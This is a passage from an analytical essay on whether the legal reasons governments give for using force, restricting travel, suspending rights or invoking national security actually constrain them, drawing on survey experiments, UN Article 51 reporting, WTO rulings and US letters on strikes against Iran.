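Iran fit this pattern in January 2020, when its military shot down a civilian airliner and officials first blamed a mechanical fault. Journalists and foreign intelligence agencies contradicted this within days, and Iran then admitted "human error at a time of crisis caused by US adventurism". Unlike the mechanical fault, US adventurism was an explanation that evidence couldn't disprove.

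This strengthens the case for requiring states to give specific facts when they justify their actions. A government that must say who attacked it, where and when may have to make a claim that an outside body can show to be false. If it only has to explain why its case is exceptional, even an authoritative reply will undo only part of the benefit it gains from the explanation.

Diplomats might react differently from ordinary Americans, so Morse and Pratt repeated the experiment with officials. They messaged about 22,000 people on LinkedIn whose profiles listed a job in a foreign or defence ministry. About 440 took part, and 285 gave usable answers. Most were mid-level staff, and 56% were American. The officials reacted much as the public had. An exception claim made them clearly less willing to punish, and a denial probably did too. The UN again cancelled the effect of the denial but not that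 of the exception claim.

The exception claim had a large effect on officials from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, lowering their willingness to punish by 0.64. It had no significant effect on officials from poorer countries, who responded to denials instead. The sample was small, so these differences could be due to chance, and the 2% response rate makes all the figures for officials weak evidence. Still, the experiment gives no support to the idea that professionals see through excuses that persuade other people.

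### Who rejects the reason

In the Security Council, a government's rivals are usually the first to call its legal reasons bad, and they are far less neutral than a UN expert body. *Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States* (Chaudoin and Lim, 2025) examines how much the accuser's identity matters. It starts with a calculation. Suppose a woman in Jakarta thinks there is a 60% chance that Russia has committed war crimes, and she hears someone accuse Russia of them. If she thinks the accuser is right 80% of the time, she should raise her estimate to about 86%. If she thinks the accuser is right only 30% of the time, she should treat the accusation as evidence of innocence and lower her estimate to about 39%.

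In October 2024, 6,742 people took part in a survey in India, Indonesia, South Africa and Turkey, countries not firmly on either side over Ukraine. Everyone read that Russia had invaded Ukraine. Some also read that the United States had accused Russian leaders of war crimes, and others read that the International Criminal Court had done so.

On average, the American accusation made people slightly less inclined to believe that Russia was guilty. Chaudoin and Lim divided people by whether they trusted the accuser and whether they already thought Russia guilty, and the American accusation didn't raise belief in any of the four groups. Among people who distrusted the United States but had already thought Russia guilty, it lowered belief by more than four points out of 100.

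On average, the Court's accusation had almost no effect on belief in Russia's guilt, but two groups reacted in opposite ways. Among people who trusted the Court and had doubted Russia's guilt, belief that it was guilty was about 65 out of 100 for those who read the accusation and 62 for those who didn't. Among people who distrusted the Court but had thought Russia guilty, belief was about 74 for those who read the accusation and 77 for those who didn't. Either gap could be due to chance, but the difference between the two groups' reactions is statistically solid.

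Making the accusation also changed people's trust in the accuser, which rose by about 1.8 points for the Court and fell by about 1.5 for the United States. The calculation can't explain this difference, since both had said the same thing. Chaudoin and Lim suggest that people may picture a court, but not a government, weighing evidence before it speaks.

The accusation in this survey was about facts, not a legal excuse, but an excuse should raise the same problem. If the United States calls a Russian letter to the Security Council a pretext, some people in Turkey may view the letter more favorably. The probability p therefore depends on both how bad a reason is and who is available to reject it.

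Public support for a military operation is higher when the governments judging it agree. Mikulaschek (2017), in *Cueing Foreign Elite Consensus or Divisions*, asked Americans about sending troops to stop an invasion or a genocide. Support was six to ten points higher if the Security Council had approved the operation unanimously than if it had approved it over dissent, though the two resolutions would have been equally valid in law. He argues that most people know little about foreign policy and treat agreement among foreign governments as a sign that the policy is sound.

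Chu (2025), in *Social Cues*, goes further and argues that people mostly want to know whether countries like their own approve. Unlike NATO, the Security Council can make a humanitarian war lawful, so people who care mainly about legality should care more about the Council's approval. In his experiments, NATO's approval raised American support for intervention even when the Council had already approved, but the Council's approval added little once NATO had approved. A sample of British members of parliament preferred an intervention backed by NATO but not the Council to one backed by the Council but not NATO. In Egypt, neither body's approval had much effect, but the Arab League's did.

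Mikulaschek's result is compatible with this, because a unanimous Council includes America's closest allies. If Chu is right, a government can get away with a strained legal reason as long as its allies accept it. An objection from one ally should also hurt it much more than a dozen from rivals, but allies have the most reason to keep quiet.

### Breaking a stated commitment

A government can also weaken its own reason by acting against it, for instance by continuing to bomb after the rocket fire that justified the bombing has stopped. The closest evidence on how people react to this comes from experiments on audience costs. In the best known, Tomz (2007, *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*) told Americans about one country invading another. In one version the president stayed out, and in another he threatened to push the invaders back with American troops but didn't. The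 invasion succeeded in both versions, but disapproval of the president was about 16 points higher when he had made the threat.

Tomz found that the loss was larger the further the president had escalated before backing down, and that politically active people reacted most strongly. They seemed to object mainly because they cared about the reputation of the country or its leader. This is better evidence than Fearon had, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that voters never care about a leader's consistency.

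Tomz's result doesn't show whether a leader would change course to avoid losing approval. Robert Trager and Lynn Vavreck, in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, pointed out that Tomz hadn't compared the approval a president loses by backing down with the approval he loses by going to war. If backing down loses him 16 points and a war would lose him 25, he'll back down. Joshua Kertzer and Ryan Brutger added in 2016 that Tomz's comparison mixes people who disapprove because the president broke his word with people who disapprove because he threatened force in the first place.

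The finding seems to hold up. In a study published in 2024, Lotem Bassan-Nygate and colleagues repeated several well-known experiments, including one on audience costs, in seven democracies, including India and Nigeria, and got broadly similar results. Party loyalty matters less than one might fear. *Is There a Trump Effect?* reports an experiment, run during the 2016 presidential transition, that identified the leader as Donald Trump, Barack Obama or simply "The President". Republicans and Democrats punished Trump equally for abandoning a threat.

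A leader can reduce the damage by explaining himself, however. In 2012 Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz reported that audiences punished a president less for backing down if he said new information had changed his mind. But *Is There a Trump Effect?* found that the president only had to say that backing down was "in America's interest". Even Democrats who doubted Trump's credibility accepted this. It is a weaker reason than new information, which other people can at least ask to see, because any leader can say that a decision is in the national interest and nearly all would.

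The excuse of new information seems to work less well for a government that does more than it promised. When researchers repeated the test with both kinds of broken commitment, new information was less help to a president who had promised to stay out and then intervened than to one who had threatened to intervene and then stayed out. A government that said it would stop bombing and carried on is more like the president who intervened. This modestly supports the idea that a published limit on the use of force is harder to explain away than an unfulfilled threat.

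Snyder and Borghard thought that voters care more about the policy than about consistency. Chaudoin's *Promises or Policies?* (2012) tested this with trade. Learning that a policy broke an international agreement mattered mainly to people who had no firm view on trade barriers, while supporters and opponents of the barriers hardly reacted. A government that breaks its word therefore has to worry mainly about the undecided, and many people may be undecided about most uses of force abroad.

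### When the accused points back

Researchers have tested hypocrisy costs much less. The closest to a direct test is *The Diplomacy of Whataboutism and US Foreign Policy Attitudes* (2024), by Wilfred Chow and Dov Levin. In their experiments, the United States criticized another government, which replied that the United States had done something similar. Americans who read this reply were less supportive of their own government's criticism and less willing to punish the other country. The reply was most effective when the American misdeed was recent and similar. American rebuttals often failed to undo this effect.

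It made little difference which country pointed to America's own record. This is surprising, because the accuser's identity mattered so much in Chaudoin and Lim's results. Perhaps people have to trust an accuser about war crimes they haven't seen, but many Americans already know something about their own country's record, so they don't need to trust whoever reminds them of it.

So hypocrisy does hurt governments in experiments, but here it hurts the one trying to enforce the rule. Suppose a government claims self-defence on thin evidence, and its rival does the same five years later. The rival can quote the first government's old letter, and that government's own citizens will be less inclined to back sanctions. A far-sighted government therefore has some reason to avoid thin claims, because each one it publishes makes its future complaints less convincing. The experiments don't show whether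 any government looks that far ahead.

### From opinions to penalties

People in these experiments could tell a survey company they supported sanctions without having to pay more for fuel, lose an export market or send a relative to fight. They also had to read the accusation and the excuse, which most people would ordinarily not see, so the experiments may overstate the effect of a minor scandal. But a single sentence in a survey is much weaker exposure than months of news coverage, so they could just as easily understate the effect of a major one.

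Public opinion and government policy can differ widely. Among South Africans in Chaudoin and Lim's study who were told of no accusation, support for sanctions on Russia averaged 3.2 on a five-point scale, slightly above the midpoint. South Africa has not joined the sanctions, and neither have India, Indonesia and Turkey, where opinion was also fairly evenly divided. In countries like these, a shift of two or three points in public opinion might matter if the government were already wavering, but oil prices, arms contracts and ministers' other concerns could easily outweigh it.

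Most of these experiments also used invented countries and mostly American respondents. Inventing a country makes it easier to isolate the effect of a reason, because people's feelings about Russia or Israel don't influence their answers. But real governments that give legal reasons have allies and enemies. A survey about one incident also can't show whether a foreign ministry that accepted a bad excuse once will refuse the same excuse months later.

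## Whether states obey the duty, and whether a reviewer changes what they write

Foreign ministries' letters are better evidence of how governments treat a duty to give reasons than surveys about invented countries are. Governments owe one another written reasons when they use force in self-defence, close their borders against a disease or suspend human rights. In most of these cases, nobody has the power to reject a bad explanation. Courts and trade panels can reject explanations given under some other duties, so comparing the two groups gives some idea of whether a reviewer changes what states write.

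### How often states report self-defence

Green found 200 reports made under Article 51 between 1998 and 2013. Iraq sent 103 of them in a little over three years, one for each alleged intrusion by American or British aircraft. The other 97 compare with roughly 141 claims of self-defence he estimated for the same period. He concluded that states now report most of their acts of self-defence, usually within a week.

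That conclusion looks generous. Only 26 of the 97 reports stood alone. In every other case the state wrote at least twice about the same matter, so the reports can't cover many more than 60 separate matters. States also sent 41 reports before using any force, and in 39 of those they only reserved a general right to defend themselves. North Korea, for instance, wrote in January 2013 that it would strengthen its nuclear deterrent to cope with American sanctions and pressure. The 141 figure is a rough estimate, so nobody can calculate a firm rate of compliance, but it may well be below half.

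States report to the Security Council under Article 51 more often than they used to. Sievers and Daws, who wrote a standard book on the Council's procedure, keep a running list of cases, which they introduce in *A historical overview of reporting under Article 51* (2021). The list, *Reporting to the Security Council Pursuant to Article 51* (The Procedure of the UN Security Council, 2020), begins in August 1951, when Egypt was defending its restrictions on shipping through the Suez Canal. It reached 100 cases on 8 January 2020, when Iran reported attacking an American air base in Iraq after the United States killed General Qassem Soleimani. Sixteen of the cases came before the International Court's *Nicaragua* judgment of June 1986 and 84 after it.

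These totals depend heavily on what counts as a report. Sievers and Daws treat the 48 letters that Argentina and Britain sent about the Falklands as two cases, and admit it can be hard to tell a report from a warning. They count seven or eight reports by Israel in its whole history, whereas Green found 24 in sixteen years. A catalogue described in Harvard Law School's *Modirzadeh briefs UN on self defense and state silence* lists more than 400 apparent Article 51 communications from 1945 to 2018. Mexico (2025) counted at least 78 invocations of Article 51 since 2021.

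Governments that don't report sometimes fight alongside others that do. By the end of 2017, eleven members of the American-led coalition against Islamic State had written to the Council about their operations in Iraq or Syria. Sievers and Daws (2017) point out in *Reporting to the Council in 2016-17 pursuant to Article 51* that Bahrain, Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had carried out air strikes for the same coalition but had sent no report. Kenya promised to report its 2011 operation in Somalia and never did.

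Some governments keep quiet deliberately. In January 2019 Israel's outgoing army chief said that Israel had hit targets belonging to Iran or its proxies in Syria and Lebanon "thousands" of times without claiming responsibility. Yet *In 2018-19, cleavages widen over self-defence reported to the Council* (Sievers and Daws, 2019) found no Israeli report between 2006 and August 2019. India bombed what it called a militant training base in Pakistan in February 2019, and its foreign secretary described the raid as a "non-military pre-emptive action". Several lawyers thought he had chosen these words to avoid claiming self-defence. A letter under Article 51 would have committed India to a view on when a state may strike armed groups abroad, and other governments could later have quoted it.

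### What the letters contain

Ashley Deeks, an American law professor, writes in Lawfare's *A Call for Article 51 Letters* that a state usually tells the UN Security Council what military action it took, what provoked it and what legal basis it claims. Most states do this very briefly. Only 26% of the reports in Green's study ran to three pages or more, and the longest was 13. When states give details, they usually describe the harm done to them. In 1998 Eritrea sent 11 pages about its war with Ethiopia, with one line on its own response.

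A state acting in self-defence may lawfully use only force that is necessary and proportionate. Other governments can't judge whether the force met that standard without knowing roughly what the state did and why something milder wouldn't have worked. Yet only three of the 200 reports mentioned proportionality, and only Iran, in 2001, seriously tried to show that its response was proportionate.

More governments have since used the same terms. In 2015 and 2016 Canada, Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Belgium all told the Council that they were taking "necessary and proportionate measures" against Islamic State or in support of Iraq's defence. The similar wording suggests that their lawyers had read one another's letters, but it doesn't show that anyone had compared the planned air strikes with a milder alternative.

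A few letters give more detail. The United States wrote in September 2014 that Iraq had asked for help, that Islamic State threatened Iraq and other countries, and that Syria was unwilling or unable to stop it. Britain and France reported little beyond Iraq's request, according to Just Security's *The United Nations in Hindsight* (2025). None of the three states broke a rule, because states have never agreed on what information a letter must include, as Obregón Fernández observes in *El deber de comunicar al Consejo de Seguridad* (2025).

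A government can fully obey the duty to report to the Security Council while committing the kind of aggression that the UN Charter exists to prevent. Russia wrote to the Council on 24 February 2022, the day it invaded Ukraine, citing Article 51 and attaching a speech by Vladimir Putin. Many governments with better cases have reported more slowly. For example, the United States' *Letter dated 10 March 2026* (2026) reported combat operations against Iran that had begun ten days earlier.

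### Who answers

Green searched every type of formal decision that the Security Council took from 1998 to 2013 and found none that referred to an Article 51 report. He also found no case of a member mentioning one in an open meeting. The Council did take 139 decisions about situations that states had also reported, but its members could have learned of those wars from the news rather than from the reports.

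Council members' legal advisers usually discuss a letter informally. It doesn't automatically lead to a meeting, and often it goes no further. By Mexico's count, the Council never discussed ten of the letters it received in 2020, seven from 2021, one from 2022 and four from 2023. A Mexican diplomat complained that his government couldn't tell whether the Council did more with the letters than act as "a filing office".

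Other governments seldom respond either. Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum (2019) concluded in *Quantum of Silence* that most of what states do and say about the right to use force draws no visible public response. The main exceptions are the countries under attack. Syria and Iraq repeatedly wrote to protest against Turkish operations on their territory, but Turkey continued the operations and sent more letters of its own.

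This silence could be dangerous for the law, because lawyers sometimes treat a failure to object as consent. Deeks notes that silence may signal support. Mexico argues that many governments never hear about the reports in time to object, so nobody should infer anything from their silence. Since 2022, Mexico has asked a UN committee on the Charter to discuss the subject. The committee works by consensus, so a minority of states has been able to block the proposal. All of those states have claimed a right to strike armed groups in countries that are unwilling or unable to stop them.

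### When silence counts as evidence

In *Nicaragua*, the International Court gave states a reason to report. The United States had armed rebels against Nicaragua's government and mined its harbours, and claimed to be defending neighbouring countries. Because the United States had limited the Court's power to apply multilateral treaties, the judges couldn't rule on Article 51 directly. They applied customary law instead, under which self-defence can be lawful without a report. But they reasoned that a government that believes it is defending itself will normally follow the Charter's procedure, so a court may count the lack of a report as one sign that the government was not "itself convinced that it was acting in self-defence".

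There is a good argument for going no further. If a missing letter made self-defence unlawful, a country under attack could lose its right to fight back because a diplomat forgot to send it. Most scholars accept this, and governments apparently do too. When France sent troops to Mali in 2013, it claimed collective self-defence but never reported it, and the European Union and the United States still supported the intervention.

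The *Nicaragua* judgment may have encouraged reporting. The United States, which lost the case, reported to the Security Council at least six times between October 1987 and December 1989. But it had already reported twice in the spring of 1986, before the judgment. The end of the Cold War also soon gave every government more reason to take the Council seriously. Sievers and Daws say that nobody can measure how much the judgment contributed.

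Whatever effect this had, the Court had made it risky for governments to send no letter but not to send a poor one, and many now send poor ones.

A poor letter can still matter if a dispute reaches a court. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the International Court of Justice quoted two American letters from 1987 and 1988 to establish the reasons the United States gave for attacking Iranian oil installations. It then examined the evidence for those reasons and found it insufficient. But the judgment came about fifteen years after the attacks, and few wars come before the Court.

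### Closing borders to disease

The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries, are meant to stop governments from closing their borders needlessly when a disease appears. A country that expects to lose its flights and trade has a reason to hide an outbreak. Article 43 allows a government to go beyond the advice of the World Health Organization (WHO), but only on scientific grounds. A government that turns away travellers or goods, or delays them for more than 24 hours, must send WHO its public health reasons within 48 hours of starting. WHO shares the reasons with other countries and may ask the government to reconsider, but can't overrule it.

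In August 2014 WHO advised against general bans on travel to or from the West African countries with Ebola. The next year, an independent panel led by Barbara Stocking reported that nearly a quarter of WHO's members had gone beyond its advice. Wendy Rhymer and Rick Speare, in *Countries' response to WHO's travel recommendations during the 2013–2016 Ebola outbreak* (2017), counted 58 such countries.

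These figures don't directly measure compliance with the duty to justify, since a country may exceed WHO's advice if it can defend its decision. But WHO sometimes had to ask for reasons that governments should have volunteered. In October 2014, Canada stopped issuing visas to most people from the affected countries, and WHO asked it to explain. Canada called the restriction a precaution and kept it.

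By 7 February 2020, WHO knew of 72 countries with COVID-19 travel restrictions, but only 23 (32%) had officially reported them. Roojin Habibi, Gian Luca Burci and other lawyers protested in *The Lancet* that month that governments were breaking their duties to report restrictions and to base them on science. By late April, every travel destination in the world had some restrictions, according to the UN's tourism agency. A government that had sent no reasons then had little to fear from the others, because they had restricted travel too.

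### Suspending human rights

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, one of the main UN human rights treaties, lets a government suspend, or "derogate from", some rights in an emergency that "threatens the life of the nation". The government must immediately tell the other parties which rights it has suspended and why, and notify them again when the suspension ends. A UN committee may criticize the notice but has no power to cancel it.

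In *Emergency and Escape* (2011), Emilie Hafner-Burton, Laurence Helfer and Christopher Fariss compared notices under this treaty and its European and American counterparts with a worldwide record of emergencies from 1976 to 2007. They found that most governments that sent notices were stable democracies or had courts strong enough to check the executive. They argued that these governments were writing largely for people at home, to assure voters, judges and interest groups that the suspension was lawful and temporary, and so gain time to deal with the crisis.

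A ruler without independent judges to satisfy gains much less from sending a notice. This fits the view that public reasons matter when an audience can punish a government. It also makes the notices hard to use as evidence of restraint, because the governments that send them already face more limits than those that don't.

In *Do governments mean business when they derogate?* (2013), Eric Neumayer studied what governments did after giving notice of an emergency. He found that autocracies violated rights more during these emergencies, while democracies showed no similar general increase. An autocrat's notice may therefore be a fairly accurate warning of repression, which is useful to other states but does little for the people he detains.

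A missing notice is ambiguous too. In the spring of 2020, ten of the Council of Europe's 47 members notified it that they were suspending rights because of COVID-19. Nearly all the others had also restricted movement or public gatherings, but many believed the ordinary exceptions in the European Convention on Human Rights already allowed this.

Unlike the UN committee, the European Court of Human Rights can refuse to accept a notice. Turkey had given notice that it was suspending rights in its south-eastern provinces, and tried to rely on that notice when it detained several members of parliament in Ankara. In 1997 the Court held that the notice didn't cover Ankara.

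National judges can act sooner. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Britain suspended part of the right to liberty so that it could hold foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely without trial. In December 2004 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled against the government. All but one of the nine judges accepted that there was an emergency, but the government couldn't explain why it needed to imprison foreigners when it left British suspects who posed the same sort of threat free. Parliament replaced detention with curfews, electronic tags and other controls in March 2005.

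This is unusually good evidence that a reviewer can change what a government does. The new controls were milder than prison, but Parliament also extended them to British citizens. The judges had found that the measure did not match the reason given for it, and ministers could partly fix that by restricting more people.

### The refusal that France did not explain

France refused to send Djibouti the judicial file from the investigation into the death of Bernard Borrel, a French judge whose body was found in Djibouti in 1995. In 2008 the International Court agreed that the convention between the two countries gave France very wide discretion to judge its own essential interests, but said that France had to use that discretion in good faith and had to give reasons for refusing.

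In June 2005 the French ambassador wrote that France could not comply, but didn't say why. France told the Court that it had given its reasons in an earlier letter. Djibouti denied receiving such a letter, and France couldn't prove otherwise. France also argued that Djibouti had since learned the reasons from the documents in the case, but the Court held that this didn't satisfy the duty.

The Court added that France could not have met the duty just by citing the article on essential interests. "Some brief further explanation" was necessary. An explanation would have let France show its good faith and might have helped Djibouti change its request to one France could grant. If the problem was a few secret documents, for example, Djibouti could have asked for the rest of the file.

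A state that receives reasons can use them to change its request, even if the state that gave them never changes its mind. People who argue over whether reasons restrain governments give this possibility little attention.

The Court declared the breach but gave Djibouti no other remedy, and France's refusal stood. It didn't order France to supply its reasons, because they had already come out in the litigation, three years late.

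### National security at the World Trade Organization

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including a "war or other emergency in international relations". This exception doesn't require the member to give reasons, and it lets the member withhold information it thinks too sensitive to share.

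For decades governments could interpret this exception broadly with little fear of a ruling. In 1975 Sweden restricted shoe imports, saying its defence planning required a domestic footwear industry. Other members doubted this, but no panel ever ruled on the claim.

A panel first ruled on such a claim in April 2019, in *Russia – Traffic in Transit*. Russia had restricted Ukrainian goods crossing its territory on their way to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. It argued that the panel had no power to review a decision about national security, and the United States, a third party in the case, agreed. The panel rejected this argument and set out a test.

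The panel decides for itself whether there was a war or an emergency, and whether the member acted while it lasted. An emergency can be an armed conflict, a latent one, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. A trade dispute isn't enough. The member may then largely decide which of its security interests are essential, but it must do so in good faith and describe them well enough to show that they are genuine. The less the emergency resembles war, the more specific that description must be. The measure must also not be an implausible way of protecting those interests. Sweden's shoe quotas would have failed the first test, because Sweden faced no such emergency.

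Russia met the requirement, though it told the panel very little. It indicated that the emergency had begun in 2014, involved Ukraine, affected the security of its border, had led other countries to impose sanctions and was publicly known. The panel thought this enough because the situation was so close to war. It also treated responsibility for the emergency as irrelevant, so Russia could rely on a crisis that it had done much to cause by seizing Crimea.

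States can fail the test. In 2020 another panel applied it to Saudi Arabia, which had cut ties with Qatar three years earlier. The panel accepted that security could explain measures that stopped beIN, a Qatari broadcaster, from hiring Saudi lawyers. But it found no plausible security reason for Saudi Arabia's failure to prosecute beoutQ, a pirate service that rebroadcast beIN's programmes.

In 2018 the United States invoked national security to put tariffs of 25% on steel and 10% on aluminium from most of the world. It had published long reports to support the tariffs, because an American statute required an investigation. The Commerce Department argued that imports were weakening industries the country would need in a war. The defence secretary, James Mattis, pointed out that the armed forces needed only about 3% of American steel and aluminium production.

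China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey challenged the tariffs. In December 2022 the panels ruled that a worldwide glut of steel and aluminium was not an emergency in international relations. The American trade representative's office replied that the WTO had no authority to review a member's national security decisions, and that the tariffs would stay. In January 2023 the United States appealed to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had no judges because Washington had blocked their appointment. The appeal kept the rulings from becoming binding. In 2025 Donald Trump raised both tariffs to 50%.

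### What review changes

An earlier American dispute over steel ended differently. In March 2002 George W. Bush imposed temporary safeguard tariffs on steel. WTO rules require a state to publish its reasons for such tariffs, and in November 2003 the Appellate Body held that American investigators hadn't adequately explained why these were justified. The European Union was ready to retaliate against about $2.2 billion of American exports. Bush lifted the tariffs within a month of the ruling, saying they had achieved their purpose.

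The reasons failed in both 2003 and 2022, so their quality does not explain the different outcomes. In the model from the sceptics' case, a reviewer raises p, the probability that others discredit a government's reasons, but does much less to raise L, the loss that follows. Bush faced a large loss because the ruling would have allowed lawful retaliation against American exporters. In 2022 the United States could keep the ruling from taking legal effect. Bargaining worked better than review for Canada and Mexico, which had retaliated early and escaped the tariffs through a deal in 2019.

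Review has a clearer effect on what governments write. WTO judges had required any country imposing a safeguard to explain which unforeseen developments caused the surge in imports. American law doesn't require this, but in 2017, when the United States was preparing a safeguard against imported solar panels, its trade representative asked the investigators for a supplementary report on that question. In 2021 a WTO panel rejected all of China's complaints about the safeguard.

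The investigators wrote that report after finding that imports were harming American producers and recommending protection, so a sceptic can fairly call it a rationalization prepared for the reviewer. It still made specific claims that China could contest, which most Article 51 letters do not, but nothing suggests that a stricter reviewer would have led to lower tariffs.

A reviewer can also push governments towards reasons that are harder to review. After the United States lost a WTO case over steel tariffs it had justified as a safeguard, it justified the next ones on grounds of national security. American law also gave the president more freedom on those grounds, so fear of the WTO may not have been the main motive. But governments have an incentive to switch reasons when a treaty subjects one kind to close review and another to almost none.

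Comparing reviewed duties with unreviewed ones can mislead, because governments accept judges more readily for trade and legal assistance than for war. The reviewed cases are therefore mostly ones that governments could tolerate losing. Derogations offer a fairer comparison because the duty is much the same with or without a court. There too, judges accepted the government's word that an emergency existed and concentrated on whether the measure fitted it. The WTO panels were willing to question whether there was an emergency, and the United States refused to accept their ruling on that point.

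van den Herik (2019), in *Article 51's Reporting Requirement as a Space for Legal Argument and Factfulness*, wants states to explain every use of force more fully, and wants institutions to test what they say. She builds on Thomas Franck's idea that a vague standard such as proportionality becomes clearer when a respected body gives a second opinion. The solar panel case suggests that this would produce fuller letters. To change the operations as well, the institution would need some power over the government that wrote to it, and the same goes for the council review proposed for AI. British judges could strike down the order on which their own ministers relied. In the Security Council, a permanent member can veto a resolution that condemns its reasons.

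## Whether a stated reason limits what a government can do next

The United States can veto any Security Council resolution that condemns its reasons for using force, but it can't take back what it has already told the Council. If stated reasons restrain governments, those earlier statements should make some later acts harder. The United States has given the Council its views on bombing nuclear sites in the Middle East three times: in June 1981, after Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor; in June 2025, after the United States itself attacked Iran; and in March 2026, after it began a much larger campaign there. This is a hard test for the idea that stated reasons restrain governments, since few governments are as difficult to punish. It is also an unusually direct test, because the same government addressed the same body about much the same subject while its position changed a great deal.

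### From Osirak to Fordow

In 1981 the American ambassador, Jeane Kirkpatrick, joined the rest of the Council in condemning Israel. Her main complaint, according to the record of the UN Security Council's *2288th Meeting* (1981), was that "diplomatic means available to Israel had not been exhausted". She also expressed considerable sympathy for Israel, quoting President Reagan's remark that it "might have sincerely believed it was a defensive move". In Just Security's *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War*, Brian Finucane, a lawyer who once helped draft American letters to the Council, quotes a broader statement of the American view, that a state's mere capacity to injure another "cannot itself be considered a sufficient basis" for using force in self-defence.

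On 22 June 2025 the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites at Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The US Mission to the UN's *Letter dated 27 June 2025* (2025) described this as collective self-defence of Israel, which had begun bombing Iran nine days before the attack. The stated aim was to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium so that it could not get a nuclear weapon. That is hard to reconcile with the position Finucane quotes.

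The United States could have argued that the 1981 principle was sound but that Iran was a different case from Iraq. In 1981 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the UN Security Council that inspectors had found nothing wrong at the Iraqi reactors. In 2025 the United States wrote that Iran had enriched uranium beyond what civilian power requires and had fired hundreds of ballistic missiles at Israel the year before. But it did not argue that these facts set Iran apart, and neither of its letters about Iran mentions Osirak.

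In a reply that the United Nations (2025) circulated, Iran cited the Security Council's 1981 resolution in arguing against the United States and called the claim of collective self-defence "legally unfounded". This attempt at rhetorical entrapment had no visible effect. The Council couldn't act against a permanent member, and many governments that might have made the same point more persuasively did not want to be seen siding with Iran.

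Kirkpatrick's complaint may have influenced the wording. In 2025 the United States wrote that "peaceful measures were exhausted", and in 2026 that they had "once again been attempted and exhausted". But a state claiming self-defence has to show that force was necessary, so the phrase could just as well come from a general checklist. It bore little relation to the state of the talks. Israel's surprise attack had interrupted the 2025 negotiations, and in February 2026, Finucane reports, the Omani mediators were expecting technical discussions the following week.

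### One war or several

The United States and Israel began the new campaign on 28 February 2026, and its opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. L'Orient Today's *At the UN, Tehran condemns strikes on Iran* reported that the American ambassador, Michael Waltz, defended the campaign in the Security Council as it began. The White House (2026) sent Congress a written report on 2 March, but the letter to the Council is dated 10 March. The 48-hour deadline that the War Powers Resolution sets for a president's report to Congress evidently worked better than Article 51, which says only "immediately".

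Writing the letter late also let the government draw on events since the operation began. The letter listed the free flow of shipping through the Strait of Hormuz among the United States' purposes in starting the operation. Trump's objectives at the outset, as the State Department later quoted them, were to destroy Iran's missiles, missile factories and navy and to keep it from getting nuclear weapons. The concern about shipping had some basis, since Iranian gunboats had threatened a tanker in early February, but there was a crisis in the strait only once Iran was retaliating for the bombing.

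The letter's central claim was that the campaign was "the latest stage in the ongoing international armed conflict" covered by the letter of June 2025. In that earlier letter, "this international armed conflict" meant the one between Israel and Iran, which the United States had joined to help Israel. By March the phrase meant America's own conflict with Iran, and the letter mentioned Israel's separately. The 2025 letter had also described the American action as "directed solely against the Iranian nuclear programme". That described one raid without promising anything about the next, and the government had reserved the right to do more. Still, in 2026 the government kept the part of its earlier reason that could justify a bigger operation and dropped the description of a small one.

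On 21 April the State Department's Legal Adviser, Reed Rubinstein, published a longer defence, which the Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the conflict in the June letter had always involved Iran, Israel and the United States. He also listed ten letters that the United States had sent the Council between 2021 and 2024 about attacks on American forces by Iran and the militias it backs, and about the American response in Iraq and Syria. He cited them as evidence of a single, continuous conflict. A foreign ministry that did not object to one of those letters in 2021 could hardly have guessed that its silence would help support a later claim that the United States was already at war with Iran itself.

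Geoffrey Corn, a retired army lawyer, and Orde Kittrie, a former State Department attorney, defend this argument in JINSA's *You Bet This Is A War of Choice. Just Not America's*, which first appeared in the Washington Post. They think Iran had triggered the right of self-defence by attacking American forces and Israel for years. According to a 2024 intelligence report, the Iranian military helped militants carry out at least 190 attacks on American forces in just over a year. Corn and Kittrie argue that once a state has the right to defend itself, it may choose when to strike and need not wait for another attack. In their view, the right lasts until the attacker loses either the will or the capacity to continue. Earlier presidents tolerated attacks or responded mildly, but Corn and Kittrie argue that this doesn't mean the two countries were at peace.

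Part of this is clearly right, since nobody expects a country under attack to redo its legal analysis every day. The law on when wars end also helps the government somewhat. Just Security's *Is the United States (Still) at War?* explains that a ceasefire normally suspends an armed conflict without ending it, and that a politician's announcement that the war is over doesn't settle whether it is. Rubinstein could point out that the fighting of June 2025 stopped without any agreement to end the conflict, and that all sides kept planning for more.

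He weakened the point by writing that none of the parties had unilaterally declared an end to hostilities. Finucane's second article, Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"*, lists statements that contradict this. In June 2025 Trump announced the "Official END" of the war, and that October the State Department counted Iran and Israel among the "8 wars in 8 months" he had ended. These statements were the best evidence against the government's later claim that the war had been continuous.

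The more important objection is that Rubinstein used the wrong body of law. Whether an armed conflict exists determines which rules soldiers must follow, such as the Geneva Conventions, but not whether a state was entitled to attack. Russia and Ukraine had been in an armed conflict since 2014, and hardly anyone thinks this made the invasion of 2022 lawful. The threshold for an armed conflict is also very low, since on the American view capturing a single soldier can be enough. If a state already in a conflict needed no new justification to attack, it could lawfully invade years after one such capture. So I think the critics have the stronger argument, even if they are wrong about whether the conflict of June 2025 had technically ended.

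Both Rubinstein and his academic allies relied on a 2016 speech by Brian Egan, Barack Obama's last Legal Adviser. Egan said that once a state has lawfully used force against an armed group such as Islamic State after an attack, it doesn't have to show that another attack is imminent before each later strike, provided hostilities haven't ended. Rubinstein applied this to a war against a state. He also said that a government in an ongoing conflict need not keep reassessing whether force is necessary and proportionate. Egan had not said that, and Finucane notes that an American framework published in 2016 stated the opposite.

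Egan gave the speech because he believed in explaining American legal views to outsiders. Keitner quotes his hope that others would see American decisions as "guided by a principled understanding" of international law. Ten years later, a successor quoted Egan's explanation as a reason not to show that a new war was necessary, which is consistent with Hurd's argument.

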